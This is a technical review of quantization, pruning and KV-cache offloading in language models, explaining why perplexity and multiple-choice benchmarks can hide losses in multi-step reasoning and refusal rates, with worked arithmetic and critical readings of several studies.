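# Fluent output and hidden loss of reasoning and safety in quantized, pruned and offloaded language models

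## How language models are compressed and how the results are usually checked

A large language model is a program that continues text using billions of numbers set during training. Running one is expensive, mainly because those numbers take up so much fast memory, so many deployers run a cheaper version. They store the numbers less precisely (quantization), remove some of them (pruning) or keep them in slower memory (offloading). The cheaper version is often about as good as the original, unmodified model, which usually has 16-bit precision. Sometimes it makes more mistakes in reasoning or refuses fewer harmful requests, while its writing remains as fluent as before. Such a loss counts as silent degradation if the usual checks also miss it.

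### How a model produces text

Before a language model runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with an ID number. The model uses the sequence of IDs to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It also converts each new token back into text immediately, as *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) describes, which is why chat answers appear bit by bit. This loop never removes a token, so a wrong digit in one line of a calculation becomes part of the input for the next.

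Compression involves three kinds of numbers. Weights are set during training and stay the same for every user. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes as text passes through its layers, which are successive processing stages. The key-value (KV) cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. The model uses these to compute the next token, and storing them avoids recomputing them at every step.

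*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts the weights of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, at 140 GB in 16-bit precision. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, holds 80 GB. The key-value (KV) cache needs another 327,680 bytes per token (80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, doubled because there are keys and values), so a single text of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB. With many users, the cache can take far more memory than the weights. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate that a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each need close to a terabyte of cache. In smaller models, the cache can far exceed the weights even with one user. *PackKV* (2025) gives 50 GB of cache against 14 GB of weights for a 7-billion-weight version of Code Llama at 100,000 tokens.

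Memory also limits speed. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight and the whole cache. Singh calculates that it performs about one arithmetic operation per byte read, while an H100 could perform roughly 295 in the same time, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. When several users are served together, the chip can use each read of the weights for all of them, but each user still has a separate cache.

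Storing weights in fewer bits therefore speeds up text generation. llama.cpp is a popular open-source program for running models locally, and a table in *quantize*, the documentation for its conversion tool, shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Going from 16 bits to a common 4-bit format shrinks the file from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB and raises generation speed from 29 to 72 tokens per second. Prompt processing slows slightly, from 923 to 822 tokens per second. The chip handles many prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic is more of a limit than it is during generation, and unpacking the compressed weights adds work for less benefit.

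### Quantization

To quantize a group of weights, software picks a step size $s$, divides each weight by it, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores only that whole number. When the model runs, it multiplies back by $s$. A common rule, which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, set out for 8 bits, makes the largest weight in the group land on the largest available integer. For $b$ bits that gives

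$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}.$$

At 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7. If the largest of a group of four weights is 1.40, the step is 1.40/7 = 0.2. Adding an outlier of 14.0 to the group increases the step to 14.0/7 = 2.0.

| Original weight | Restored with step 0.2 | Restored with step 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.41 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.40 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 14.0 (outlier) | not in the group | 14.0 |

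The rounding errors on the four ordinary weights add up to 0.12 in the fine version and 1.92 in the coarse one, sixteen times as much. The coarse version rounds three of the four weights to zero.

The effect of these errors depends on the activations, because a layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the correct sum, excluding the outlier's contribution, is 1.90. The fine version gives 1.8 and the coarse version gives 2.0, so both are off by 0.1, because the coarse errors happen to mostly cancel. If the last input changes to 0, the correct sum is 0.50, but the fine version gives 0.4 and the coarse version gives 0. A badly quantized layer can therefore be nearly right on one piece of text and very wrong on another.

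The basic remedy is to divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own step, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its block. With blocks of 64 weights and a 32-bit step, Dettmers and colleagues calculate that storing the steps adds half a bit per weight, which they reduce to 0.127 bits by quantizing the steps too. This storage is one reason "4-bit" files use more than 4 bits per weight. Q4_K_M, the format in the Llama example above, averages 4.89.

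*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that rounds the weights in turn. After each rounding, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on some sample text as close as possible to the original. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses sample text to find the channels with the largest activations. It scales up the weights for those channels before rounding and scales the inputs down to match, which reduces the error where it would do most harm. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp. Its quantized types give each block of 32 weights its own step size, or divide "super-blocks" of 256 weights into smaller groups with their own step sizes. They also leave some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. NF4, the format in *QLoRA*, spaces its 16 levels unevenly, with the levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

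Lin and colleagues measured how much more some weights matter than others. When they rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, its perplexity (a prediction score, explained below, where lower is better) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits brought it back down to 11.39 when they chose the channels by the size of the activations. Choosing the 1% with the largest weights only lowered it to 22.37.

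All of these can work as post-training methods, which convert a finished model. Frantar and colleagues converted a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one chip. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model is learning, so that the other weights can adapt to it. Rounding has no useful slope for a training algorithm to follow, so the trainer has to approximate one, and the whole procedure takes far more computing time than a conversion.

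Deployers can also quantize activations and the KV cache. The notation W4A16KV8 means 4 bits for weights, 16 for activations and 8 for the KV cache. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weight-only quantization, which saves memory and time spent reading weights, from weight-activation quantization, which also lets the chip multiply in low precision. Recent chips support very short floating-point numbers as well as whole numbers. FP8 uses 8 bits. MXFP4 uses 4 bits per value plus one scale shared by every 32 values, while NVFP4 has finer scales and averages 4.5 bits per value, according to *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* (Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues, 2026).

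Quantization formats can't be ranked by the number of bits alone, because block size, the treatment of outliers and the choice of which parts of the model to keep at higher precision also matter. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, in which each additional bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter, but this assumes well-behaved weights without outliers.

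### Pruning and offloading

Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Weight pruning sets single weights to zero, which saves memory only if the file format can skip the zeros. The coarse rounding in the table above also set three weights to zero. Layer pruning removes whole processing stages, and llama.cpp's conversion tool can quantize a model and delete, for example, layers 20 to 22 in one command. Expert pruning removes some of the alternative sub-networks, called experts, in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token. A community upload, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, combines expert pruning with extreme quantization. The 8-bit version takes 1,453.9 GiB and the uploader's lowest-bit version takes 539.7 GiB, which falls to 503.3 GiB when the experts are cut from 896 to 832.

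Deployers can also prune the KV cache by deleting the entries of earlier tokens that seem unimportant. This is called eviction, and it is irreversible, so the model cannot use a deleted passage that later becomes relevant.

Offloading stores weights or cache entries in the computer's main memory or on disk, without deleting any, and fetches them when the chip needs them, which adds delay. Li and colleagues give bandwidths of 1 to 5 terabytes per second for a chip's own memory, at most hundreds of gigabytes per second for main memory, and a few gigabytes per second for a solid-state disk.

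Exact offloading changes only where the model's numbers are stored. The software still fetches everything the computation needs, so the model computes the same thing as before, apart from tiny rounding differences if another processor adds the numbers in a different order. If a model gets noticeably worse under exact offloading, the cause is more likely to be a software fault than the method.

Approximate offloading saves waiting time by fetching only part of the cache or by using a coarser copy of it. ShadowKV, one of the systems that Bocharnikov and colleagues examined, keeps on the chip an average of the keys for every eight consecutive tokens, compares the current token with these averages, and loads the groups that match best. By default it loads 1.56% of the cache, and it also compresses the keys. Unlike with eviction, a passage missed at one step can still be loaded at the next, but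 the token that the model chose without it stays in the answer. Exact and approximate systems are both called "offloading", so a buyer can't tell from the word alone whether the computation has changed.

### The usual checks

After converting a model, people most often measure its perplexity. The software feeds the model an existing text and records, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a text $X$ with $t$ scored tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as

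$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given all the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4: on average it is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

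A perplexity score is meaningful only in comparison with others measured under identical conditions. Hugging Face measured one version of GPT-2 twice on the same text and got 19.44 when it cut the text into separate pieces, but 16.44 when the pieces overlapped, which gave the model more context. Scores also depend on the tokenizer, but a compressed model and its original usually share one, which makes perplexity convenient for comparing them.

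Contributors to llama.cpp conventionally measure perplexity on the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, according to the project's *Perplexity* documentation. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scores 6.23 at 16 bits, 6.41 in the Q4_K_M format, 7.86 in the 3-bit Q3_K_S and around 60 in a format of less than 2 bits. The documentation gives no threshold for an acceptable increase. The same program can also measure KL divergence, which is how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities lie from the original's, but this is optional and requires first saving the original's predictions, a 37 GiB file for Llama 3. The Qwen developers' guide, *llama.cpp*, starts with conversion and ends with a WikiText perplexity run.

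Some checks are even more limited. *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports perplexity measured on 12 chunks of 512 tokens, about 6,000 tokens in all. Removing the 64 experts raised perplexity from 1.919 to 1.963, a change smaller than the stated uncertainty on either number.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the other common measure. The software usually appends each answer option to the question and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens, often correcting for length. The highest-scoring option counts as the model's answer, so the model doesn't generate any text. Compression can shift all of these scores without changing the result, as long as the right option still scores highest.

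In tests that require a long answer, the model may have to generate hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes input for the rest, and a program then looks for the final result in the text. Kurt ran both multiple-choice and long-answer tests on 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the most compressed version, Q3_K_S, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 72.51% to 71.87%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to solve in writing, fell from 77.63% to 68.31%. The test format can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell by about four points. Most of the loss disappears with slightly more bits, as in Q4_K_M, which scored 77.41% on GSM8K.

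People also check compressed models informally by opening a chat window, trying a few prompts and reading the answers. llama.cpp's example goes straight from the conversion command to a chat session. An informal check catches a model that repeats itself or produces gibberish, but a reader who doesn't redo the arithmetic will miss a wrong sum in a well-written paragraph. Kurt describes practical advice on choosing a GGUF format as mostly anecdote and perplexity figures.

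### What counts as silent degradation

The term applies only when the compressed model has lost something, its output still reads well, and it has passed the checks the deployer ran.

A real loss means the compressed model does worse than the original on the same task, with the same prompts and settings, by more than chance would produce. One of Kurt's 5-bit versions scored 79.08% on GSM8K, a point and a half above the original. Kurt warns against reading such a gain as an improvement, and the same caution applies to a drop of that size.

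The fluency condition excludes failures such as loops and broken sentences, which may reflect serious damage but are obvious to users.

Whether a deployer notices that compression has degraded a model depends on which checks they run. Q3_K_S would have looked fine to a deployer who ran only HellaSwag, but one who measured perplexity would have seen it rise from 7.32 to 8.96 and had good reason to look further. Bocharnikov and colleagues similarly complain that developers of approximate offloading tested it mostly on tasks that need only one or two facts from a long text, so losses on more demanding work "may go unnoticed".

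WikiText, HellaSwag and GSM8K are even less suited to detecting a loss of safety, which here means a fall in the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. None of the three contains such requests, so a model could stop refusing them altogether and still score the same if its other abilities held up.

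## Theory: why average scores can hide damage to reasoning

Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy are averages, so gains in one place can offset losses in another. For perplexity, two tokens are enough to show it. Suppose the original model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.25 and 0.25, and the compressed model gives them 0.5 and 0.125. Perplexity depends only on the product of the probabilities, which is 0.0625 in both cases:

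$$\text{PPL} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.25}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.125}} = 4.$$

If compression doubles the probability a model gives to one correct token and halves the probability it gives to another, perplexity stays the same, because it weights every token's log-probability equally. But if the first token is "the" and the second is a digit in a calculation, the loss matters more than the gain.

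### Cancellation in perplexity and accuracy

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real compressed models. They compared the log-probability that Llama-2-13B gave to each token of WikiText-2 before and after quantization. The differences were roughly symmetric around zero, so decreases for some tokens offset increases for others.

In one demonstration, adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities left perplexity at 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of tokens the model would have picked correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

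The demonstration exaggerates the problem, though. The added noise leaves probabilities that no longer add up to 1, and a real model always rescales its probabilities so that they do. Rescaling would have raised perplexity by roughly a fifth even at the lowest noise level, judging by the KL divergence of 0.20 that Dutta and colleagues measured there ($e^{0.20} \approx 1.22$). More generally, if the original model's probabilities match how often each token really occurs, any departure from them makes perplexity worse on average. Because the match is imperfect, some changes in perplexity can cancel out, but large random damage will usually raise it noticeably. Dutta and colleagues are also unsure that random noise represents compression accurately.

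Accuracy hides changes more easily. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks and counted flips, which are questions that only one of the two models, original or quantized, gets right. Accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 2%, while flips reached 13.6%. The model with the most flips also lost 2.4 points of accuracy, so its score did show some of the change. Only the gentlest scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and left activations unquantized, kept flips below 1.5%. Removing layers or weights also steadily increased flips but barely changed accuracy.

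On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, between 12% and about 30% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The 30% case, Cohere's Command R+ in 4 bits, also showed up in accuracy, which fell from 69.5% to 50.3%. The 8-bit version scored exactly the same as the original, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped. On 1,319 test problems, that works out to 82 that went from right to wrong and 82 that went from wrong to right. Compression may not have caused all of these flips, since unmodified models' answers also flip between runs.

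### Why wrong answers turn right

The even exchange is surprising because a four-option question has three wrong answers, so random disturbance should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance using the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's most probable option and its second most probable. A small disturbance can change the answer only if the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama-2-70B chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on questions it got wrong.

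In their figures for this model and a 4-bit version of it, the original got about 632 of every 1,000 MMLU questions right and 368 wrong. Quantization changed 5.0% of the right answers, a loss of 32. It also changed 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 49, and about 24 of those became correct. That half is more than the third expected by chance, because the correct option is often the model's second choice. The net loss is 8 questions in 1,000, or 0.8 points, although 56 answers flipped between right and wrong.

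The balance depends on these proportions. More noise would also overturn answers with large margins, most of which are right. The same reasoning applies to generated text, where *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds the damage at tokens whose top two candidates are nearly tied.

An even exchange doesn't matter to a user who cares only about the average score on that kind of question, as Dutta and colleagues accept. They call flips a warning that behavior has changed, which may or may not lead to visible harm. Their evidence of harm comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama-2-70B chat fell from 7.43 to 7.02 when quantized to 4 bits, but the 13B model rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same scheme, which they attribute to noise in the grading. If grading noise can add 0.3 points, a drop of 0.4 is not strong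 evidence by itself. All six schemes lowered the 70B score, which strengthens the evidence, although the six comparisons share one baseline.

Their reading of individual answers shows more clearly what fluent damage looks like. One question asked what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases. The original model gave the expected answer, a larger radius and a longer period. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions both answered that the radius would shrink, and both supported this with tidy paragraphs about gravity and conservation laws. The original's explanation was also muddled, since it held potential energy constant while the satellite climbed, so a right answer doesn't prove sound reasoning in the original model either.

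### When perplexity ranks correctly but understates the loss

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that perplexity ranks compressed versions of a model very well, which it could not do if gains always offset losses. They left the weights of four small models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) in 16 bits and quantized the activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, they applied a rotation, which mixes the channels so that a few huge values become many moderate ones, and they undid it afterwards.

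At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%. Accuracy on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, fell by 10 to 23% relative to the original. Reading comprehension fell less, by at most 6% when the answer was in a short passage. Yet in 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy.

A deployer choosing between two such versions can therefore reasonably pick the one with lower perplexity. But a 7% rise in perplexity doesn't mean a 7% loss in accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose 7%, from 7.81 to 8.36, and it lost about 10% of its correct answers on one quiz set and 15% on another. There's no natural way to convert between the two measures, so whether perplexity "understates" the damage is partly a matter of units. A deployer needs to know the accuracy loss itself, which perplexity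 doesn't measure.

These losses also far outnumbered the gains. Out of 2,000 questions, each model at its best 4-bit setting lost 139 to 164 that it had answered correctly and gained only 44 to 58 that it had missed. The contrast with Dutta and colleagues is likely because an open question has no short list of options, so a wrong answer that changes rarely becomes the right one. That can't be the full explanation, because GSM8K is also open-ended and its flips did balance at 8 bits. Perhaps a small change to its weights can help a model solve a problem it narrowly missed, but can't supply a fact it doesn't know.

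The lost facts were mostly obscure. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured obscurity by how many of the other three models could answer the question. In three of the four models, quantization removed 43 to 51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6 to 9% of those that all the others gave. Ordinary text contains few obscure facts, so perplexity barely changes when a model loses them.

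The ranking can fail when the errors differ in structure. One control experiment replaced Llama-3.2-3B's quantization error with random noise of the same overall power. Perplexity was almost the same (8.94 against 8.84), but the noisy model lost 506 of its 777 correct answers, while the quantized one lost 227. A more practical case is Qwen3-1.7B, where a 6-bit version without rotation lost about twice as much on one quiz set as a rotated version with slightly lower perplexity. This happened in only one of the four models.

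All of this is about remembered facts and reading. It shows that an average can hide damage, but the claim that reasoning is especially vulnerable rests on a different argument.

### Small errors in long chains

Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of an error-free solution is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n.$$

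Now compare an original model with $p = 0.99$ and a compressed one with $p = 0.98$.

| Steps | Original | Compressed | Gap in points | Share of the original's successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 24 | 40% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 12 | 87% |

A test of single steps would show a difference of one percentage point, which many benchmarks are too small to detect. Over 50 steps, the same difference eliminates two-fifths of the correct solutions. The gap in percentage points peaks at about 70 steps and then shrinks, because the original model also fails most of the time by then. The relative loss keeps growing, so it's the better quantity to test.

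The formula needs strong assumptions, including that errors are independent and that every step of every problem carries the same risk. Suppose instead that the compressed model makes no errors on nine problems in ten and has a success rate of 0.80 per step on the tenth. The average per step is still 0.98, but the chance of completing 20 steps is now 0.90 instead of 0.67, because the errors are concentrated in a tenth of the problems, and a single error is enough to fail a problem.

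The simple formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, but many current models check their work and go back when something looks wrong. If the compressed model corrects 80% of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.36 to 0.82. An original model that corrects the same share would reach 0.90, so the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 9. But compression could also damage the ability to notice mistakes. If the compressed model corrected only 50% of them, its chance would be 0.61. The formula is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the loss in models that correct themselves.

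### Testing the chain argument

In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Mistral-7B with 4-bit NF4 weights. They sorted GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic steps in the reference solution.

| Steps in solution | Problems | Original | 4-bit | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 427 | 57.4% | 53.4% | 4.0 | 6.9% |
| 3–4 | 663 | 43.0% | 38.0% | 5.0 | 11.6% |
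| 5–6 | 199 | 18.6% | 20.1% | −1.5 | none |
| 7 or more | 30 | 6.7% | 13.3% | −6.6 | none |

The relative loss nearly doubles from the first row to the second, but the theory predicts a larger increase. If those groups average 1.5 and 3.5 steps, a constant loss per step that produced 6.9% in the first would produce about 15% in the second. Beyond four steps, the original model gets fewer than 21% of problems right, too few for the comparison to be informative.

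This is much weaker evidence that errors accumulate than the "direct empirical proof" Han and colleagues call it. The gaps come to about 17 problems in the first group and 33 in the second, and Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If flips were as common as the 18% that Dutta and colleagues found for 4-bit Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, chance alone could move the first gap by about 4 points and the second by about 3. The one-point growth between them would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Problems with more steps also tend to have longer texts and larger numbers, so the number of steps may not be what makes them fragile. The 8-bit version adds a little support because it shows the same trend, with relative losses of 2.4% and 7.7%.

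The theory has less support in larger models. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4% on GSM8K against 76.9% for the original, and the 4-bit 72B model scored 91.7% against 91.9%. Han and colleagues argue that the noise still builds up at every scale but becomes "invisible" because the chains are too short to reveal it. That's possible, but their data don't show it. They also say quantization noise helps larger models escape from dead ends. But on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the 8-bit version of their 32B model lost 6.4 points and the 4-bit version gained 6.3, which suggests that the measurement is unreliable.

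The chain argument is arithmetically sound but has little direct evidence behind it. It explains how a loss that doesn't show up in short tasks could harm performance on long ones. Whether this happens in a given model depends on factors such as its size and its ability to recover from errors, and only testing the model on long tasks can show whether it does.

### Gradual loss and outright collapse

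Compression to very low precision disrupts a model's basic workings, whereas the theories so far treat compression as noise that leaves them intact. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual prompts such as "The capital of [X] is".

When the 4-bit version got a fact wrong, the correct answer was usually still among its top five candidates. In provisional predictions read off at each layer, the correct answer emerged in the middle and later layers, as it did in the original model, but more weakly. In the 2-bit version, the correct answer never emerged and its final rank was in the thousands.

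Copying the original model's activations into the early layers of each compressed model, at the last token of the subject's name, restored much of the 4-bit model's performance. It barely helped the 2-bit model, whose later layers couldn't use correct information even when they received it. Quantizing only the first two layers to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model had kept.

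The gradual kind of damage could also be repaired without retraining. In Llama, keeping the first two layers at 8 bits and amplifying the output of the most confident layer recovered 75% of the facts that the 4-bit version had lost. The test used only lost facts, so it doesn't show whether the repair affected facts the 4-bit version had kept.

The same model's scores on broader tests show where a hidden loss of reasoning is most plausible.

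| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the 2-bit version has lost all measurable ability on both tests. It also produces loops and meaningless numbers, which any user would notice. The damage is harder to notice in the 3-bit version, which keeps about 63% of the original's advantage over guessing on MMLU but only 18% of its GSM8K score. Zhou and colleagues found that its internal patterns, like those of the 4-bit version, partly recover in the deeper layers. A model can therefore lose most of its mathematical ability without the general breakdown that would reveal the loss.

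*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), a companion study by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, gives another reason why tests on ordinary text can mislead. They measured the size of the rounding errors relative to a layer's correct output. This ratio depends on the activations as well as the weights. With 3-bit weights, activations from GSM8K mathematics problems lined up with the errors more than those from WikiText or HellaSwag did. The same compressed model was therefore noisier on mathematics even before it made a mistake in its written reasoning.

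Errors also build up from layer to layer while the model computes one token. The study describes this with

$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l,$$

where $R_l$ is the relative error entering layer $l$, $Q_l$ is the new error that the layer adds, and $G_l$ is the factor by which the layer magnifies or shrinks the error it receives. In the middle layers of small Qwen3 models, $G_l$ stayed above 1, so errors grew. In larger ones it was mostly close to 1 or below. This fits the near-absence of accuracy loss in the largest models that Han and colleagues tested.

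Across more than 800 evaluations, the study found little support for the idea that reasoning is uniquely fragile. Performance mostly held at 4 bits. At 3 bits, a GPTQ version of Llama-3-8B kept 58% of its advantage over guessing on knowledge tests, 60% on reasoning tests and 85% on commonsense tests, which measure everyday plausibility.

### Do outlier weights carry reasoning?

A popular hypothesis is that reasoning depends on a few unusually large numbers in the model and that compression destroys these first. The hypothesis is reasonable, but most of its testable parts are poorly supported by the evidence. A legal article on the website jwc-global gives a forceful version, in which compression has "clipped rare, high-magnitude outlier weights" that support multi-step reasoning, while the common patterns behind fluent prose survive. The article calls the result "Fluency–Reasoning Divergence"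 and argues that vendors of legal AI should be liable for it.

Outliers mostly damage their neighbors, because standard rounding preserves the outlier but rounds small values near it to zero, as in the earlier example with the weight of 14.0. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured this effect in activations and found that, without rotation, 93 to 98% of the values entering one type of layer rounded to zero at 4 bits. Some methods clip large values on purpose, because a smaller step preserves the rest better. In the rotated version of Llama-3.2-3B, clipping values at 70% of the maximum halved the loss on one of the quiz sets.

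The article also confuses weights with activations, describing "activation outliers" as a kind of weight. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found large outliers in activations but no substantial ones in weights. Many 4-bit models, including the ones the article is about, round only the weights.

The evidence suggests that the outliers at least partly support fluency. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which outlier channels in the last layer help the model predict frequent tokens. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with OPT-6.7B, protecting the channels with the largest activations undid most of the rise in perplexity. This result is also difficult to reconcile with the hypothesis that those channels matter for reasoning and not for fluent text, because protecting them then shouldn't have helped perplexity much.

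Other common methods besides AWQ also protect influential channels. The 8-bit method LLM.int8() keeps outlier channels in higher precision, and SmoothQuant shifts some of the difficulty from activations to weights, which are easier to round. SpQR stores the most sensitive weights with more bits. An engineer who "turns a dial" from 16 bits to 4, as in the article's opening scene, would normally use a method of this kind.

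The article also claims that attention layers, which select what earlier text to use, are far more sensitive to compression than feed-forward layers, which process what attention selects. Zhou and colleagues quantized each part separately and tested the models on facts that the fully quantized 4-bit versions had lost. In two models, they found the opposite of what the article claims. Llama-3.1-8B kept 54% of these facts with only attention quantized and 38% with only the feed-forward layers quantized, and Mistral-7B showed a similar difference. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, quantizing either part had about the same effect. Feed-forward layers contain more of the weights, so some of the difference may reflect how many weights were quantized more than how sensitive they are, and recalling a fact isn't legal reasoning. Still, these results don't support the article's claim.

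The article's reading of the technical literature is biased in the same direction. It reports that Liu and colleagues found significant risks below 8-bit weights or 16-bit activations, then calls 8-bit "the danger zone" and 4-bit "functionally unsafe for complex logic". The claim about 8-bit doesn't follow even from the article's own paraphrase. Han and colleagues, who are not defenders of quantization, summarize recent studies as showing almost no loss with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The "up to 32.39%" drop that the article quotes from another paper is a worst case, not a typical result. The article also wrongly treats perplexity as a measure of how natural a model's own prose sounds.

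One of its examples weakens its argument. In the example, a hypothetical model assigns 72% to the correct page number of a case and 14% to a wrong one, with the suggestion that compression could reverse their order. A 58-point margin rarely flips, so a near tie would have been a better example.

*CodeQuant2* (2026) provides the best evidence for some link between outliers and reasoning. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes long chains of thought, activation outliers were strongest at the first generated token and weaker later. Errors at the start can affect everything that follows, so outliers may do disproportionate harm there. But this explanation depends on when rounding errors occur and doesn't require any weights specialized for reasoning.

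A compressed model can stay fluent while its reasoning gets worse even if outlier channels play no special role. In ordinary prose, many words are much more likely than any alternative, so moderate noise doesn't change them, and where two words are nearly tied, either may read well. In a calculation, some steps have only one correct token, and a single error can spoil the result. Evenly spread noise could therefore produce the pattern that the article describes. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could protect the outlier channels in one compressed model and an equal number of random channels in another, then adjust the precision elsewhere so that both have the same perplexity. If the first model reasoned better, that would be real support for the outlier hypothesis.

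## Benchmark experiments on quantized models

The most direct way to test whether quantization harms long reasoning is to give the original and the quantized model problems that require it. Liu and colleagues did this with seven open models that write a chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek made six of them by distillation, training Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 800,000 samples from its stronger model R1. The seventh, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

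### Long reasoning at different bit widths

The five tests were GSM8K, MATH-500 (mathematics problems of mixed difficulty), AIME-120 (120 problems from a hard American mathematics competition), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). A model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and answers to the competition problems exceeded 10,000.

The table gives the change in the five-test average, in percentage points, for the methods that Liu and colleagues recommend. These are AWQ for weights, QuaRot for the KV cache, and FlatQuant for weights, activations and cache together. QuaRot uses rotation, while FlatQuant learns a separate transformation for each layer. QuaRot failed on the two smallest Qwen models, so their cache results are for a simplified version of KVQuant instead.

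| Model | Original score | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | All at 8 bits | All at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.7 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −1.3 | −11.0 | −0.4 | −10.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.3 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −1.7 | −5.0 | +0.9 | −10.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 71.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −1.3 | −4.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −0.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
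| Llama 8B | 59.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −0.1 | −5.8 |
| Llama 70B | 74.1 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −0.6 | −2.9 | +0.4 | −3.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | −1.6 | −5.2 | −0.1 | −4.4 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Using 8 bits throughout barely lowered scores, and neither did using a 4-bit cache in the larger models. Three-bit weights lowered every model's score by more than 3 points, a loss Liu and colleagues class as "risky". With 4-bit weights, only three of the seven models lost no more than 1 point, even using the better of AWQ and GPTQ for each model. Liu and colleagues' description of 4-bit weights as nearly lossless, with a drop of at most 1%, is therefore too favorable.

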